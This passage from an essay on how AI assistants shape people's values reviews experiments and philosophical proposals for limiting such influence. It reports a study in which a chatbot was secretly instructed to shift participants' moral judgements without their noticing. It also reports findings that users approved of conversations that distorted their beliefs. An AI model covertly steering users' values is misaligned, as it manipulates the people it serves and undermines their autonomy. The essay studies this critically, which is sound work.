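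The chatbots' messages may not have caused the shift. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading and required typed replies, so extra thought could explain some of it. The conversations could also raise new considerations, whereas the fixed text could not. Whatever the cause, an AI trying to learn someone's values faces the same practical problem. If it asks Ana what matters to her just after they have discussed the museum, her answer may partly reflect the discussion. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values beforehand, separately, or after a delay.

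A chatbot instructed to persuade may have a longer effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight events were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After rating four of the events, participants discussed each for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. After rating the other four, they chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven people rated the events again about two weeks later.

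| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so it always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Ratings tend to move that way anyway, because an extreme answer is often partly due to chance and the next one is usually less extreme (*regression to the mean*). The table's average for the neutral chats doesn't rule out this effect, because it mixes high ratings that would drift down with low ones that would drift up.

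Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral-chat ratings into high and low ones. Neither group changed significantly straight after the chat, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate effect. The lasting effect is less certain because the high ratings in the neutral condition also fell over the next two weeks, so some of the leniency in the table might have appeared without any persuasion. The change in low ratings over those two weeks did not differ significantly between the two conditions. A better test would compare the first and last ratings directly, separately for high and low ratings. Having a neutral partner discuss the same events would also help, since thinking about a manager's motives for five minutes could itself soften people's judgement.

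Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. This suggests they didn't notice its aim, though nobody seems to have asked them directly. They were judging particular events, so the study doesn't show that their broader values changed.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with chatbots that gave the same facts but framed them around different values. The framing changed people's preferences on average, but some participants whose politics clashed with the framing moved further the other way. An AI that suggests a value can also strengthen someone's commitment to the opposite one.

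### What each creation view asks of an AI

If Sartre is right that people invent their values, an AI should leave Ana's choice open. It can tell her about the museum's hours and pay, and point out when she talks as if she had no choice, but it shouldn't tell her that she is a born teacher. The chatbots in Rahman's experiment gave no verdict and people's priorities still shifted, so withholding one isn't enough. Sartre's pupil knew roughly where his adviser stood, but Ana can't easily know what her assistant tends to emphasise, so it could show her which considerations she raised and which it added.

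On Street's view, the AI should test whether a judgement fits the rest of Ana's standpoint. It might point out that coaching the debating team doesn't fit her wish to help struggling pupils. It should then ask which judgement she would rather give up, since she may choose to give up the wish. The AI also has to use judgements that are really hers. If it once wrote that she puts her pupils first, and now counts that among her values, it is checking her against its own words. Sartre would also worry that an AI that keeps testing Ana for consistency may discourage her from breaking with her past.

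On Taylor's view, an AI has more to do, because finding the right words can help to form a value. When Ana describes her Sundays with her mother, the assistant could ask whether "guilt" is the right word, offer "resentment" as an alternative, and mention what each fails to explain. She must have a real chance to reject both. Asking "Is that right?" may not be enough, since people in the choice-blindness experiments defended answers they had never given. The assistant would do better to ask for her own words first, then check a week later whether she still uses the ones it suggested.

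If life stories help to form values, the AI should let Ana tell her own. It could draft either of her stories in seconds, but its choice might make the museum look like a betrayal or like the natural next step. It can still check facts, for instance by reminding her that her diary mentions two reading lessons, not a whole summer of them. It would also do better to remember dated events than an interpretation of them. For example, it could record that she "turned down a partnership in 2019" rather than that she "gave up money for her true calling", so that she can decide what the choice meant.

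Some people already hand over much more than this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found people asking it to judge their partners or write their romantic messages word for word. Some later regretted sending these messages, saying things like "it wasn't me". Severe cases of the problems the researchers looked for occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Sharma and colleagues call values "participatory" but also say that each person must discover them. These claims can both be true if people discover their values partly by helping to form them, and in either case an AI that does all the discovering or forming leaves the person out.

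### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape what people value and propose to control how. They divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They also separate what an AI does from how its designers have it present information and ask questions, since both can change a person. The AI should try to improve the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

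- *Inner coherence:* it may not create too much conflict between the layers.
- *Reflective endorsement:* the person, looking back at the end, should not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence:* it may not move the person's preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity:* it may not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
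- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Several of these constraints fail if used alone. Tom would have less inner conflict if he stopped caring about his family, so an AI could satisfy the first constraint by making him a worse father. Bob might look back on his conversion to conspiracy theories with delight, which would satisfy the second. The limit on influence is meant to exclude such cases, and the rule about beliefs would probably exclude Bob's.

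The limit on influence has a technical gap, however, because Kanwal and Tran measure influence by comparing a person's *expected* preferences with and without it. Suppose an AI tossed a coin to decide whether to push Ana hard towards the museum or equally hard towards the school. Her expected preferences wouldn't change, so the formula would show no influence, even though the AI would have pushed her either way. Measuring the typical size of the change would close this gap.

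Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human one, but for personal advice it isn't obvious whether to imagine Ana with no assistant, with a good friend, or with her mother. Clara's case is harder still because, left alone, she will go on serving her husband. An AI that helped her try work of her own could therefore exceed its limit, while one that praised her devotion might stay within it. Kanwal and Tran recognise that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path is harmful, but they leave open which changes count as improvements.

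Keeping options open also has drawbacks. The museum will want an answer by Friday, and if de Beauvoir is right, Ana can make teaching her value only by returning to it when she could do something else. An assistant that kept reminding her of other careers would make that harder.

### Recording what people attend to

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) focus on how an AI should represent values. They think preference rankings mix values up with habits, addictions and social pressure. Free text has a different weakness, since people may accept wording an AI suggests, which the AI may then take as proof of what they value. They propose *thick models of value*, which give values a definite structure that people can inspect and challenge. If Ana said she wanted to be healthier, an assistant built this way might ask whether she meant having more energy and enjoying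 exercise, or getting better blood-test results.

Their main example, Moral Graph Elicitation, draws on Taylor's philosophy. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, and records this as their value if they care about it for more than its usefulness. Some people first said that the girl shouldn't have an abortion because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they considered things like whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and the result were fair.

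Of these proposals, this is the closest to Taylor's idea of articulation, and it shares his difficulty. The interview may have helped people find what lay behind their first answer, or it may have led them to something milder that they didn't quite believe. A person who thinks scripture settles the matter has lost something if the record mentions only mentors. People can also find a procedure fair even when it has misdescribed them. To test this, researchers could have two different language models interview the same people and compare the results. They could also add a value that a person never expressed and see whether the person rejects it. Edelman and colleagues themselves say that how to tell real moral assistance from subtle manipulation is an open question.

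### Who decides which influence is acceptable

Each of these proposals requires someone to make a judgement that can't be derived mathematically. At present, AI companies mostly make it, intentionally or not, when they decide what to reward in training and how an assistant asks questions. Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial incentives often conflict with users' well-being. Users' ratings are a poor safeguard. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave more approval to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

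A vote would be a reasonable way to decide which methods an AI may use on anyone. Most people could agree that an assistant shouldn't have secret instructions to change a user's moral views, as Teng's chatbot did, and outside researchers could check by measuring users' values before a conversation and again some weeks later. But voting is a bad way to decide the direction of Ana's life. As Strawson saw, people hold conflicting ideals that a society can leave them free to pursue, and a majority who admired teachers would have no right to steer her back to the classroom.

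Within those limits, Ana could decide what influence she will accept. She might let her assistant question her reasons but forbid it to praise her choices. Even so, a person's later requests can conflict with her earlier instructions, as another of Carroll's examples shows. Alice asks her AI to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her some. The second request may reflect a passing craving or a considered change of mind. The assistant could remind her of the first request and her reasons for it, and ask whether those reasons still matter to her. It would then have to accept that the reminder may influence her answer.
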